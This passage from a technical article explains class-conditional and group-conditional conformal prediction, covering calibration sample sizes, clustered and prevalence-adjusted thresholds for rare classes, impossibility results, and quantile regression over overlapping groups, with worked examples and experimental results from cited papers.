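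Kladny and colleagues know of Vovk's guarantee but consider it informative only for very large calibration sets. This is a fair concern with the usual threshold, where even 200 examples and a 90% target support a claim of only about 86% coverage at 95% confidence. Changing the threshold allows the full 90% claim from 29 examples but makes the prediction sets larger. Kladny and colleagues also exempt several related methods from their criticism, including learn-then-test and risk-controlling prediction sets, which build a confidence level into the procedure. Their objection therefore applies to anyone who calibrates with ten examples and reports 90% coverage without the confidence level, but not to conformal calibration in general.

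### Claims about every class at once

Suppose a system has 100 classes with 299 calibration examples each, and every threshold is the highest score in its class. Each class has a 5% chance of realised coverage below 99%, so we should expect about five classes to fall short. The chance that none does is about 0.6%. The 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99% applies to any one class named in advance, but not to all 100 classes at once.

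The standard correction uses the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one class falls short to the sum of the classes' individual probabilities of falling short. To keep this sum at most δ, we allow each of the K classes to fall short with probability at most δ/K. For 100 classes and 95% confidence overall, this is 0.0005 per class. The table shows how many examples each class then needs, again with the highest score as the threshold.

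| Coverage | One class | Each of 100 classes | Each of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 73 | 94 |
| 99% | 299 | 757 | 986 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 7,598 | 9,899 |

The number of examples needed per class grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so each tenfold increase in classes adds a fixed number per class. Still, a joint claim of 99% coverage for 100 classes takes 757 labelled examples per class, or 75,700 in total. Because examples of different classes are independent, an exact calculation can replace the union bound, but it lowers the requirement only to 754 per class.

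A claim about several labels of the same image needs a similar correction. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* reports prediction sets for 14 criteria that a passport-style photograph must satisfy. Without a correction, all 14 sets contained the right answer for only 27% of photographs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of claims, raised the target for each criterion to 99.3% and joint coverage to 91%. But with a separate threshold for each class, this target requires at least 139 examples of each class for a finite threshold, and violations are rare. So "violation" entered almost every set, and the system asked for every photograph to be retaken.

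According to the study, its main safety concern, accepting a photograph that violates a particular criterion, needs no such correction because the class-conditional guarantee already limits that error for each criterion. Developers should therefore decide which claim they need before they collect data. A claim about pedestrians alone is no harder to support when the system also recognises 99 other classes.

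### Checking the coverage of a class

Measuring a class's coverage on a test set is noisy too. If the realised coverage is exactly 90%, the coverage measured on 50 test examples of the class has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Estimating the realised coverage to within two points with 95% confidence requires about 860 examples of the class. For rare classes, a test set of that size is often harder to obtain than the calibration set.

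Testing repeatedly with new calibration sets combines both kinds of variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the measured coverage then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution and approaches it as the test set grows. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also notes that a small test set exaggerates the spread. With 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, realised coverage has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Coverage measured on 50 test examples each time has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using the beta-binomial distribution to check an implementation. Developers can simulate the average coverage it implies over repeated trials and compare this with the result on real data. A clear mismatch probably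 means the code has an error.

Testing one class directly can also support a confidence claim. If 299 new pedestrian images produce no misses, we can be 95% confident that coverage for pedestrians is at least 99%, by the same formula as before. Vovk notes that his guarantee closely resembles this kind of bound from held-out data. The test requires no assumption about how the developers chose the threshold, but it needs 299 images beyond those used for calibration.

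To summarise many classes in one number, Ding and colleagues use the average class coverage gap:

coverage gap = average over classes of |measured coverage of the class − target coverage|

On ImageNet, a shared threshold had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Separate thresholds had a larger gap with an average of 10 examples per class (7.7 points), a similar gap with 20 (5.4), and a clearly smaller gap with 50 (3.4). Based on such experiments, Ding and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds are a good choice once the rarest class has about 100 calibration examples, though they caution that this number depends on the data and the score.

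The coverage gap treats coverage of 100% and 80% as equally bad, although only the second endangers anyone by missing a pedestrian. Part of the 7.7-point gap comes from classes with infinite thresholds, which are always covered. The gap also averages absolute errors, so test noise in opposite directions does not cancel. If every class had exactly 90% coverage and 25 test examples, the measured gap would still be about 4.9 points.

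Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose a diagnostic that does not require a large sample in every group. They record whether each test case's prediction set contained the true label, train a classifier to predict this outcome from the input's features, and evaluate the classifier on held-out cases. If coverage were 90% for every kind of input, no classifier could do better in the long run than a constant prediction of 90%.

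In the version they recommend, the classifier divides the left-out cases into those where it predicts coverage above the target (the upper group) and those where it predicts coverage below it (the lower group). For a 90% target, the diagnostic is:

(share of cases in the upper group) × (coverage there − 90%) + (share of cases in the lower group) × (90% − coverage there)

Apart from sampling noise, this figure cannot exceed the true average deviation from 90%. A clearly positive value is therefore evidence of uneven coverage, but a value near zero may only mean that the classifier missed the pattern.

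Braun and colleagues tested the diagnostic on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcome was. Standard conformal prediction had a true average deviation of 9.8 points, which the classifier-based diagnostic estimated at 9.1 points with 1,500 test cases. The coverage gap was only 1.6 points, almost the same as the 1.4 points for ideal intervals with equal coverage everywhere. This poor result reflects the choice of groups as well as the metric, because they formed the groups by automatic clustering on all eight features. Groups based on the one relevant feature would have shown the difference much more clearly.

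The diagnostic is also limited for rare classes because its result is an average over all test cases. The experiments concern coverage given the features of tabular data, not coverage given the true class. The classifier could use the true label as well, and the reasoning would still hold, but the result would still be an average. If a class has only 10 cases among 1,500 and the prediction sets miss all of them, they add just 0.6 points to that average. The diagnostic can find widespread problems that nobody thought to look for, but it can't replace testing an important class on enough examples.

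A survey study illustrates how easily noise in the calibration and test data can obscure the effect of separate thresholds. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how 4,591 American adults rated the expected impact of AI on a five-point scale. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by education and by race or ethnicity, then compared a shared threshold with separate group thresholds at a 90% coverage target over 100 random splits of the data. On average, the calibration data contained 32 people from the smallest group and 355 from the largest.

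For each split, Rafe and Das measured the difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. For their strongest model, this difference averaged 13.5 points with the shared threshold and 14.7 points with separate thresholds. The average prediction set also grew slightly, from 3.24 to 3.28 of the five answers. They conclude that separate calibration is not a dependable way to make coverage fairer in such surveys.

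Their figures for coverage within each group, which is what the guarantee concerns, seem more favourable to separate thresholds. Averaged over the 100 splits, coverage in the 12 groups ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with the shared threshold, and four groups fell below 90%. With separate thresholds, it ranged from 89.7% to 93.5%, so every group came very close to the target or exceeded it. Coverage for Black college graduates, the lowest of any group with the shared threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, although their sets grew by 0.44 answers on average.

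The difference in coverage between groups within a single split is mostly noise. The smallest group has about 31 people in each test set, so its measured coverage has a standard error of more than five points. Even if all 12 groups had exactly 90% coverage, test noise alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the highest and lowest figures in a typical split. Separate thresholds add calibration noise. With 32 calibration examples, realised coverage falls below 85% in about 12% of calibrations. Rafe and Das are right that nobody should expect equal coverage across groups this small from a single calibration, but their result does not contradict the group-conditional guarantee. They also tried moving the thresholds of small groups towards the shared one, a simple form of pooling. This reduced the average difference to 13.3 points, but the adjusted thresholds no longer have a coverage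 guarantee.

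## Sharing calibration data between similar classes

Ten calibration examples are too few to estimate a class's threshold precisely, and a threshold computed from all classes together may be badly wrong for that class. A developer can instead pool the class with others whose scores have similar distributions. If two classes have the same distribution of scores, the right threshold for one is also right for the other, and their combined examples give a more precise estimate of it. However, finding out which classes are similar also takes data.

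### Clustered conformal prediction

Ding and colleagues introduced clustered conformal prediction in the 2023 paper that compared flamingos with water jugs. The method has four steps.

1. Split the calibration data at random into one part for clustering and another for setting thresholds.
2. In the clustering part, sort the scores of each class and note the values 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the way up the list, along with the value at 1−α if that is a different level. These few numbers describe the class.
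3. Sort the classes into M clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for M centres such that each class lies close to its nearest one. Each class has a weight equal to the square root of its number of examples, so classes with more data have more influence on the centres.
4. In the second part of the data, pool the examples of all classes in a cluster and compute one threshold from them in the usual way. A candidate label enters the prediction set if its score is at or below the threshold of its cluster.

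The clusters group classes by how well the classifier handles them, not by what the objects look like. Water jugs and screwdrivers could share a cluster if they are equally hard to recognise.

The user has to choose the number of clusters, M, and the share of the data used for clustering. Ding and colleagues use a share of K/(75+K), where K is the number of classes with enough examples. For 1,000 classes, this is 93%. They then choose M so that the remaining data contain at least 150 examples per cluster on average. With 20 examples per ImageNet class, this rule gives about four clusters.

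### Guarantees for clusters and for classes

Clustered conformal prediction is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction with clusters as cells. The clusters are formed without the scores in the second part of the data, so the ranking argument applies within each cluster. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α among cases whose true class belongs to a given cluster. This guarantee is exact and would hold even if classes were assigned to clusters at random.

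However, this guarantee is also an average, taken over the classes in the cluster, so one of them could still have very low coverage. A guarantee for each class requires the classes in a cluster to have similar score distributions. Ding and colleagues measure similarity by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of two classes' scores that fall at or below the cut-off. With the shared ImageNet threshold, for example, coverage of flamingos and water jugs differed by 48.4 percentage points, so the measured distance between these classes is at least 0.484.

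If no two classes in a cluster are more than ε apart, each class has coverage of at least 1−α−ε.

- At any given threshold, the coverage of any two classes in the cluster differs by at most ε.
- The coverage of the cluster is a weighted average of the coverage of its classes, so no class can be more than ε below it.
- Averaged over calibration sets, the cluster's coverage is at least 1−α.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, for instance, every class in the cluster has at least 87% coverage. But k-means does not guarantee any limit on ε, and estimating ε takes a lot of data. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a score distribution estimated from 10 examples can be wrong by about 0.4 at some cut-off, at 95% confidence. Reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 740 examples of the class, which is enough to give the class its own threshold. Testing the class's coverage directly at the chosen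 threshold needs less data, and can take as few as 29 new examples for a 90% target.

### The experiments of 2023

Ding and colleagues compared shared, separate and clustered thresholds on four image collections with between 100 and 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned a neural network for each collection, drew calibration sets with an average of 10 to 150 examples per class, and measured coverage on the remaining images. The target coverage was 90%, and they repeated the split ten times. The table gives the average coverage gap in percentage points and the average number of labels per prediction set, both for the softmax score.

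| Data and average examples per class | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 7.7, size 354.4 | gap 4.9, size 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 5.4, size 23.0 | gap 3.9, size 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 2.8, size 4.2 | gap 2.8, size 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 10 | gap 7.0, size 3.1 | gap 8.7, size 469.4 | gap 6.9, size 3.1 |
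| iNaturalist, 75 | gap 7.0, size 3.2 | gap 4.8, size 55.3 | gap 5.3, size 3.8 |

Clustering helped most on ImageNet with 20 examples per class, where it reduced the gap by a quarter and added less than one label to the average set. With 10 examples it made little difference. This may be because a class needs nine examples in the data used for clustering to join a cluster, and nearly half of the thousand classes would have fewer by chance. On iNaturalist with 75 examples per class, separate thresholds gave a slightly smaller gap than clusters, but their sets were almost 15 times as large.

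The benefit of clustering also depends on the score. With adaptive prediction sets (APS), which already even out coverage, shared and clustered thresholds both had a coverage gap of 2.6 points on ImageNet with 20 examples per class. Clustered thresholds with the softmax score came close to this gap once there were 75 examples per class, and their sets had 2.7 labels, compared with about 26 for APS.

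From these results, Ding and colleagues recommend a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than 10 examples and clusters when classes average around 20 to 75. Their evidence doesn't extend to very rare classes. To measure coverage reliably, they removed every class with fewer than 250 images from iNaturalist, the only collection with strong imbalance.

### Rare classes in the null cluster

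A class with too few examples in the clustering part goes into what Ding and colleagues call the null cluster. For coverage targets of 90% or more, the minimum is the number of examples a class needs to get a finite threshold of its own. Classes in the null cluster get the threshold computed from all classes together, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. They have no class-conditional guarantee, and the cluster guarantee does not apply to them as a group either.

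If the classes in the null cluster are harder than average, the method can even miss its marginal target. When all classes share one threshold, extra coverage of easy classes makes up for misses in hard ones. Clustering gives the easy classes their own threshold, so their coverage is little more than 90% and can't offset a shortfall in the null cluster. This probably explains why Ding and colleagues, in a later paper on long-tailed data (2025), measured marginal coverage of about 88% for clustered thresholds on two datasets, with a 90% target.

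A stricter coverage target makes the problem worse because a class then needs more examples to join a cluster. In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) ran the method with a 95% target on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. Every class ended up in the null cluster, so the method reverted to a single shared threshold.

The 2025 paper by Ding and colleagues also tests a fuzzy form of pooling, which sets each class's threshold using examples from every class but gives more weight to those from similar classes. It worked better when they judged similarity by how common the classes were in the training data than when they compared estimated score quantiles. They think the quantile estimates were too noisy with so few examples per class, which is also a reason to doubt clusters of rare classes. A final calibration on held-out data gives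 the fuzzy method an exact marginal guarantee, but not one for each class.

### Giving rare classes more weight

The main methods proposed in the 2025 paper lack the class-conditional guarantee but are meant to improve coverage of rare classes in practice. Ding and colleagues tested them on Pl@ntNet-300K, which contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, which covers 8,142 species of plants and animals. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 105 species had no calibration examples.

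The first proposal changes the score and keeps one shared threshold. The prevalence-adjusted softmax (PAS) score is:

score = − (softmax value of the label) / (frequency of the label in the training data)

Suppose a classifier gives a softmax value of 0.5 to a species that makes up 5% of the training data and 0.02 to one that makes up 0.01%. The ratios of softmax value to share of the training data are 10 and 200, so the rarer species has the lower score and enters the prediction set first.

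This ratio is the right one for macro-coverage, in which every class counts equally. Including a class in the sets for a certain kind of image adds one label per such image, and raises macro-coverage in proportion to the share of that class's images that are of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the gain per added label is proportional to the probability of the class given the image, divided by the frequency of the class. We therefore get the highest macro-coverage for a given average set size by adding labels in decreasing order of this ratio. This assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a classifier only estimates them. PAS has an exact guarantee of 1−α marginal coverage, while improvements in macro-coverage are only observed in experiments.

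The second proposal takes a weighted average of the two usual thresholds:

threshold for a class = τ × (its separate threshold) + (1−τ) × (the shared threshold)

The user picks τ between 0 and 1, and an infinite separate threshold counts as 1, the highest possible softmax score. The method guarantees marginal coverage of only 1−2α. The weighted average of the two thresholds is never below the smaller one, so the set can miss the true label only if the label's score is above at least one of them. The score exceeds each threshold with probability at most α, so the probability of a miss is at most 2α.

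Ding and colleagues construct an example in which marginal coverage falls to (1−α)², or 81% for a 90% target. A class that makes up 10% of the cases always scores 1. Its separate threshold is 1, and the shared threshold is 0.5. For any τ below 1, the average of the two thresholds is below 1, so the sets never include this class. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee for individual classes. On real data, marginal coverage stayed at or above 90%.

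These are their results on Pl@ntNet-300K with a 90% target:

| Method | Species with coverage of 50% or less | Macro-coverage | Marginal coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 38.9% | 52.5% | 90.7% | 1.57 |
| Separate thresholds | 0% | 97.6% | 91.2% | 780 |
| Clustered thresholds | 39.8% | 51.3% | 88.2% | 1.57 |
| Shared threshold with PAS | 16.7% | 75.5% | 90.2% | 2.57 |
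| Interpolation, τ = 0.9 | 24.8% | 67.1% | 90.1% | 2.24 |
| Interpolation, τ just below 1 | 9.8% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 7.58 |

PAS more than halved the number of poorly covered species while adding one label per set. Its effect was smaller on iNaturalist-2018, where macro-coverage rose from 84.9% to 87.5% and the average set grew from 10.9 to 11.3 labels. Interpolation with τ just below 1 reached 94.7% macro-coverage there with an average of 55.8 labels per set, while separate thresholds produced sets of 7,430 labels. The figures for individual species are imprecise because 69% of the Pl@ntNet species and 90% of the iNaturalist species have fewer than 10 test images.

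Sets with hundreds of labels are useful only to someone who can pick out the correct label. Ding and colleagues simulated one user who always recognises the correct label if the set contains it and another who chooses from the set at random. Separate thresholds worked well for the first user but very badly for the second. PAS worked reasonably well for both.

If some classes matter more than others, the user can multiply the PAS ratio by a weight for each class. Ding and colleagues did this for the 33 at-risk species in Pl@ntNet-300K. Higher weights improved the average coverage of these species, increased set size mildly, and had no visible effect on the other species. Coverage of a particular species can still be zero. Without extra weights, PAS never covered *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub with only four images in the data.

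### Penalties for common labels

Liu and colleagues also change the score. They call the most common classes, which together make up half of all cases, the head, and the rest the tail. Their tail-aware method adds a penalty to the score of any head label that ranks low among the classifier's guesses. Some head labels then drop out of the sets, and calibration makes up for the lost coverage by letting in more tail labels.

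On the more unequal of two long-tailed versions of ImageNet, with the softmax score and a 90% target, the tail-aware method reduced the difference between head and tail coverage from 7.5 to 1.2 points, while the average set grew from 15.4 to 17.9 labels. A simpler Mondrian method, with one threshold for the head and another for the tail, reduced the difference to 2.0 points with an average of 17.2 labels. It also has an exact guarantee for both groups, whereas the tail-aware method guarantees only marginal coverage. Liu and colleagues prove that for some setting of the penalty, head coverage exceeds tail coverage by no more than it does under the standard method. This result is weak because switching the penalty off also satisfies it.

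A softer variant scales the penalty by class frequency to even out coverage across all classes. With APS, it reduced the coverage gap from 19.0 to 15.9 points at a similar set size. With the softmax score, the gap fell from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but the average set grew from 15.3 to 37.6 labels. These improvements are hard to interpret because the test data had only 2,453 images for 1,000 classes. If a class has two test images and its true coverage is exactly 90%, its measured coverage differs from 90% by 16 points on average. Separate thresholds had the smallest gap in the comparison, 10 points, but included almost every label in every set.

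### Calibrating ranks

Yuanjie Shi and colleagues proposed rank-calibrated class-conditional prediction (RC3P) in 2024 to shrink the prediction sets that separate thresholds produce. To be included, a label must meet its class's threshold and rank among the classifier's top k guesses, with a different k for each class. The method chooses k by estimating how often the true label ranks below the top k.

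Ding and colleagues object that RC3P must estimate both the threshold and the ranking errors for every class, and that both estimates are poor for rare classes. They also point out that RC3P makes these estimates on the calibration data, which breaks exchangeability and explains why marginal coverage sometimes fell below the target. Choosing the rank limit k on separate data would preserve exchangeability, because k would then be part of a fixed score, but it would leave fewer examples for estimating the thresholds.

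Liu and colleagues measured coverage of only 89.6% for RC3P with a 95% target, which they attribute to unstable estimates of the ranking errors. However, coverage and set size were almost the same as in their run with a 90% target, so the problem may be partly in how they applied the method. At least in these experiments, RC3P can't be assumed to reach its intended class-wise coverage without measuring it.

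### Training with a separate penalty for each class

A developer can also train the model to produce scores better suited to conformal prediction. Conformal training adds a penalty for large prediction sets to the usual training objective. Earlier versions used one penalty weight for all classes, which let the common classes dominate. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate weight for each class. After each pass through the training data, the method measures the average set size for each class on validation data. It raises the class's weight if the average is above a target of one label and lowers it if the average is below.

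One test of the method used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with unequal numbers of training images per class. With the softmax score and a 90% target, ordinary training gave prediction sets averaging 8.3 labels and a coverage gap of 6.9 points. The best earlier conformal training method gave 4.2 labels and 4.9 points, and the new one gave 3.0 labels and 4.5 points. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new method's gap with the APS score was 4.5 points, larger than the 3.5 points for one of the earlier methods.

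The conformal calculations during training are approximate and guarantee nothing. The exact guarantee comes from ordinary calibration afterwards and is only marginal, so the smaller coverage gaps were observed but are not guaranteed. Marani and colleagues left the calibration and test sets unchanged, so classes that were rare in training were not rare in calibration. In that situation, a developer could also get an exact class-conditional guarantee by calibrating a separate threshold for each class. When calibration examples are scarce too, better training may shrink the prediction sets, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for a finite threshold.

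### Combining several images of one object

Sometimes more information is available about the new case. For example, users of the plant identification app Pl@ntNet can submit several photographs of the same plant. In *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) compute a conformal p-value for each photograph and candidate label, using only calibration examples with that label. They then combine each label's p-values across the photographs.

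One way to combine the photographs' prediction sets is to keep each label that appears in at least half of them. In general, this guarantees only 1−2α coverage for each class, so the individual sets need a higher coverage level to reach the original target. Fermanian and colleagues improve on this by assuming that, within the true class, the new photographs' scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores and with each other. The number of sets that contain the true label then follows a known beta-binomial distribution, which we can use to calculate how many votes to require.

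Suppose a class has 99 calibration examples and the user submits five photographs, each with a 90% prediction set. The probability that all five sets contain the true label is 59.7%, and the probability that exactly four do is 31.7%. Keeping only the labels that appear in at least four sets therefore gives 91.4% coverage for the class. This guarantee is exact under the assumption, and requiring four sets excludes more wrong labels than requiring a simple majority.

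The same theory implies that extra photographs can partly make up for missing calibration examples. With three calibration examples and three photographs, the six scores can be divided between the two groups in 20 equally likely ways. A rule that drops a label only when all three photographs score above all three examples therefore drops the true label 5% of the time. With a single photograph, the class would need nine calibration examples to meet a 90% coverage target.

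The assumption may fail for photographs of one plant, though. They are often taken in the same light, and their scores are likely to be more alike than those of random photographs of the species. If the three photographs are nearly identical, the rule loses the true label about a quarter of the time. Voting has a similar problem. Suppose every photograph's set contains the true label for half of the plants in a species, but only 80% of the sets do for the other half. Coverage per photograph is 90%, but the true label has only an 86.9% chance of getting at least four votes out of five.

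The Bonferroni correction makes no assumption about how the photographs relate to one another, although each photograph on its own must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples of its class. It drops a label only if at least one of the p-values is below α divided by the number of photographs. With five photographs and α = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.02, so a p-value can fall below it only if the class has at least 50 calibration examples.

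## Groups that overlap, and why they must be named in advance

Every case has exactly one true class, so classes never overlap, but many other groups do. For example, a patient can be both elderly and diabetic. Only uninformative prediction sets can guarantee coverage for every possible group, or for every single input. If the developer names a limited collection of groups in advance, however, several methods can guarantee coverage for each one, even when they overlap.

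### Why no useful method covers every input

The most demanding guarantee, which Vovk calls object-conditional validity, treats each input as its own group. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data, adapting a proof by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

- Take a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution. Pick an input that practically never recurs, such as a particular photograph.
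- Pick any label, say "teapot". Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in a tiny neighbourhood of this photograph, where the true label is always "teapot".
- If the neighbourhood is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from it. The method then sees the same data in both worlds and outputs the same prediction sets.
- In the second world, the set for this photograph has to include "teapot" at least 90% of the time. The same must then hold in the real world.

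This applies to every label because the label was arbitrary, so the sets are on average at least as large as those of a classifier with random scores. For numerical forecasts, the prediction set has infinite length at least 90% of the time.

The proof depends on the input not recurring. If the only feature is a patient's blood group, a method can calibrate on earlier patients with the same blood group. Assumptions about the data also help. Vovk mentions that informative prediction sets can have coverage at each input when the data follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. Other researchers assume that similar inputs have similar label distributions, and get coverage at each input in the limit of infinite data. But a developer can rarely check such assumptions.

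### Why no useful method covers every large group

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) consider guaranteeing at least 1−α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without specifying the groups in advance.

Raising marginal coverage to 1−αδ achieves this, just as it does for a single rare class. For 90% coverage in every group of mass 1%, that means 99.9% marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that nothing essentially better exists when no single input has positive probability. The expected length of the prediction set is at least the lowest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of:

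(1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ)

Here L(1−cαδ) is the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage of 1−cαδ when the true data distribution is known. With c = 1, the expression is the length needed for marginal coverage of 1−αδ. With smaller values of c, the method aims for even higher coverage but outputs an empty set in a randomly chosen share of cases.

The trick saves very little width. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all inputs. An interval with 90% coverage then extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, and one with 99.9% coverage extends 3.29. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 3.28 standard deviations. Protecting every group of mass 1% therefore doubles the width of the intervals, even in this easy case where all groups already have equal coverage.

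Groups must be named in advance because otherwise a group can be built around the prediction rule's mistakes. Suppose each input has only one correct label, and a fixed rule misses 0.2% of all cases. The missed inputs, combined with enough correctly handled inputs to make up 1% of the population, form a group with only 80% coverage. To guarantee at least 90% coverage for every group of that size, the rule may miss no more than 0.1% of all cases. Noisy labels don't remove this problem. When inputs never repeat, no one can tell from a finite sample whether the labels are noisy or are fixed for each input but change erratically between inputs.

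### Naming groups before calibration

Only the misses define that group, so nobody would have thought of protecting it. A useful guarantee has to exclude such groups by limiting the collection of groups it covers.

Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be chosen so that, for every subset of them, some group contains the points in that subset and none of the others. Even a simple collection, such as all groups of the form "all inputs within some distance of a given point", has a VC dimension of 2,002 when the inputs have 2,001 numerical features. They prove that with 1,000 labelled examples, this is large enough that any method valid for all exchangeable data faces the same lower bound as before. A finite list of K groups has a VC dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of K, so a list of 1,000 groups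 has a VC dimension of at most 9.

The developer also has to draw up the list without looking at the calibration scores, because the proofs assume that the groups don't depend on them. Searching through results for groups with poor coverage can produce false alarms. If an analyst checks 1,000 groups, each with 50 test cases and a true coverage of exactly 90%, we should expect about three to show coverage of 76% or less by chance. If a search does turn up a plausible problem, such as poor coverage in fog, the developer can add fog to the list and recalibrate with fresh data.

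### Cutting groups into cells

Mondrian conformal prediction needs 1,024 disjoint cells to handle ten yes-or-no attributes, so even a large calibration set leaves few cases in each cell. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation with 15,000 calibration cases and ten independent yes-or-no features, each answer equally common. Dividing these cases among 1,024 cells would leave an average of about 15 per cell. The two answers for each feature also define 20 overlapping groups of about 7,500 cases each.

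Crossing the ten attributes would create 1,024 cells with an average of only 15 cases each. About 46 cells would have fewer than nine cases and therefore an infinite threshold at a 90% target. Real attributes are rarely so evenly distributed, so many more cells would be nearly empty. With 20 attributes, there would be over a million cells. Crossing would also guarantee coverage for every combination of ten answers, when the developer only wanted to protect 20 groups.

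### The most cautious threshold

Barber and colleagues propose computing a threshold for each group from all calibration cases in that group, whatever other groups they belong to. A new case gets the highest threshold among its groups. An elderly diabetic patient, for instance, gets the higher of the thresholds for elderly and for diabetic patients.

By the ranking argument, each group's own threshold would cover its members with probability at least 1−α. A higher threshold only adds labels to the prediction set, so it can't reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues designed the full version for collections that may be infinite. It skips groups that look smaller than δ in the calibration data and uses a slightly higher coverage target to compensate for this selection. Neither step is necessary with a short, fixed list.

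The method usually covers too much. Members of an easy group who also belong to a difficult one get the difficult group's threshold, which pushes coverage in the easy group above the target. The more groups a case belongs to, the wider its prediction set tends to be.

### Quantile regression on group membership

Jung and colleagues avoid most of this excess by choosing all the thresholds together. In their method, BatchGCP, each group g has a coefficient λ_g, and the threshold for an input x is:

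threshold(x) = starting value + sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x

The starting value can be a constant or the output of an earlier model. The method then chooses the coefficients that minimise the average pinball loss on the calibration data. For a score s and a threshold t, this loss is:

- (1−α) × (s − t) if s is above t
- α × (t − s) if s is at or below t

With α = 0.1, each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. This imbalance produces 90% coverage in every group at once.

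- Raise the coefficient of one group by a tiny amount. The thresholds of all its members go up by that amount, and no other threshold changes.
- For each member whose score is above its threshold, the loss falls at a rate of 0.9. For each member whose score is below, it rises at a rate of 0.1.
- At the minimum, no small change can reduce the loss, so the two effects must balance: 0.9 × (members above) = 0.1 × (members below).
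- Therefore 90% of the group's members score below their thresholds.

Each group has its own coefficient, so this balance holds for every group, even when groups overlap. It is exact on the data used for the fit, except for scores equal to their thresholds. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study a related property called multiaccuracy, which requires a model's average prediction to be correct within every group in a collection. BatchGCP applies the same idea to quantiles. Both belong to multi-group learning, which seeks one predictor that works well for many overlapping groups.

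To compare the methods, suppose a system estimates the distance to objects on the road, and the score is the size of its error. On dry days, errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Darkness and rain each double the errors, which reach 2 metres on dry nights and rainy days and 4 metres on rainy nights. The four situations are equally common, and there is enough calibration data to ignore sampling noise. The target is 90% coverage for three named groups: all cases, night and rain. The table gives the threshold in each situation, with coverage in brackets.

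| Method | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night | All night cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (60%) | 80% | 90% |
| Most cautious threshold | 2.4 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 3.2 m (80%) | 90% | 95% |
| Quantile regression | 0.8 m (80%) | 2.0 m (100%) | 2.0 m (100%) | 3.2 m (80%) | 90% | 90% |
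| Four separate cells | 0.9 m (90%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 3.6 m (90%) | 90% | 90% |

Coverage is the same in rain as at night. The shared threshold falls short of the coverage target in both groups, while the other three methods meet it. Quantile regression meets it with an average threshold of 2.0 metres, compared with 3.0 metres for the most cautious threshold. On dry days, the most cautious threshold allows for errors of 2.4 metres, although the actual errors never exceed 1 metre.

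However, quantile regression covers only 80% of cases on rainy nights, because the guarantee applies only to the named groups and nobody named that combination. The regression adds a fixed amount for darkness and another for rain, but the errors on rainy nights are larger than this sum allows for. The averages for night and for rain still meet the target because dry nights and rainy days get extra coverage. A developer who wants the guarantee to apply to rainy nights has to name them as a group in advance.

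### Experiments with quantile regression

In the simulation with 20 groups, Jung and colleagues made the labels noisier for cases with more "yes" answers, and some features added much more noise than others. They set a 90% target and repeated the experiment 50 times. BatchGCP came very close to 90% coverage in all 20 groups. The most cautious threshold over-covered nearly all of them, especially those with little noise. A shared threshold under-covered the noisy groups.

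The next experiment used real data from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large government survey, to predict people's incomes in each of the ten largest states. Each state's records were split into 60% for training the model, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The named groups were men, women and the five largest of the survey's nine racial categories, and the coverage target was again 90%. In California, averaged over 50 random splits, BatchGCP had almost exactly 90% coverage in all seven groups. The shared threshold covered some groups too little and others too much. The most cautious threshold considerably over-covered two groups and generally gave wider intervals.

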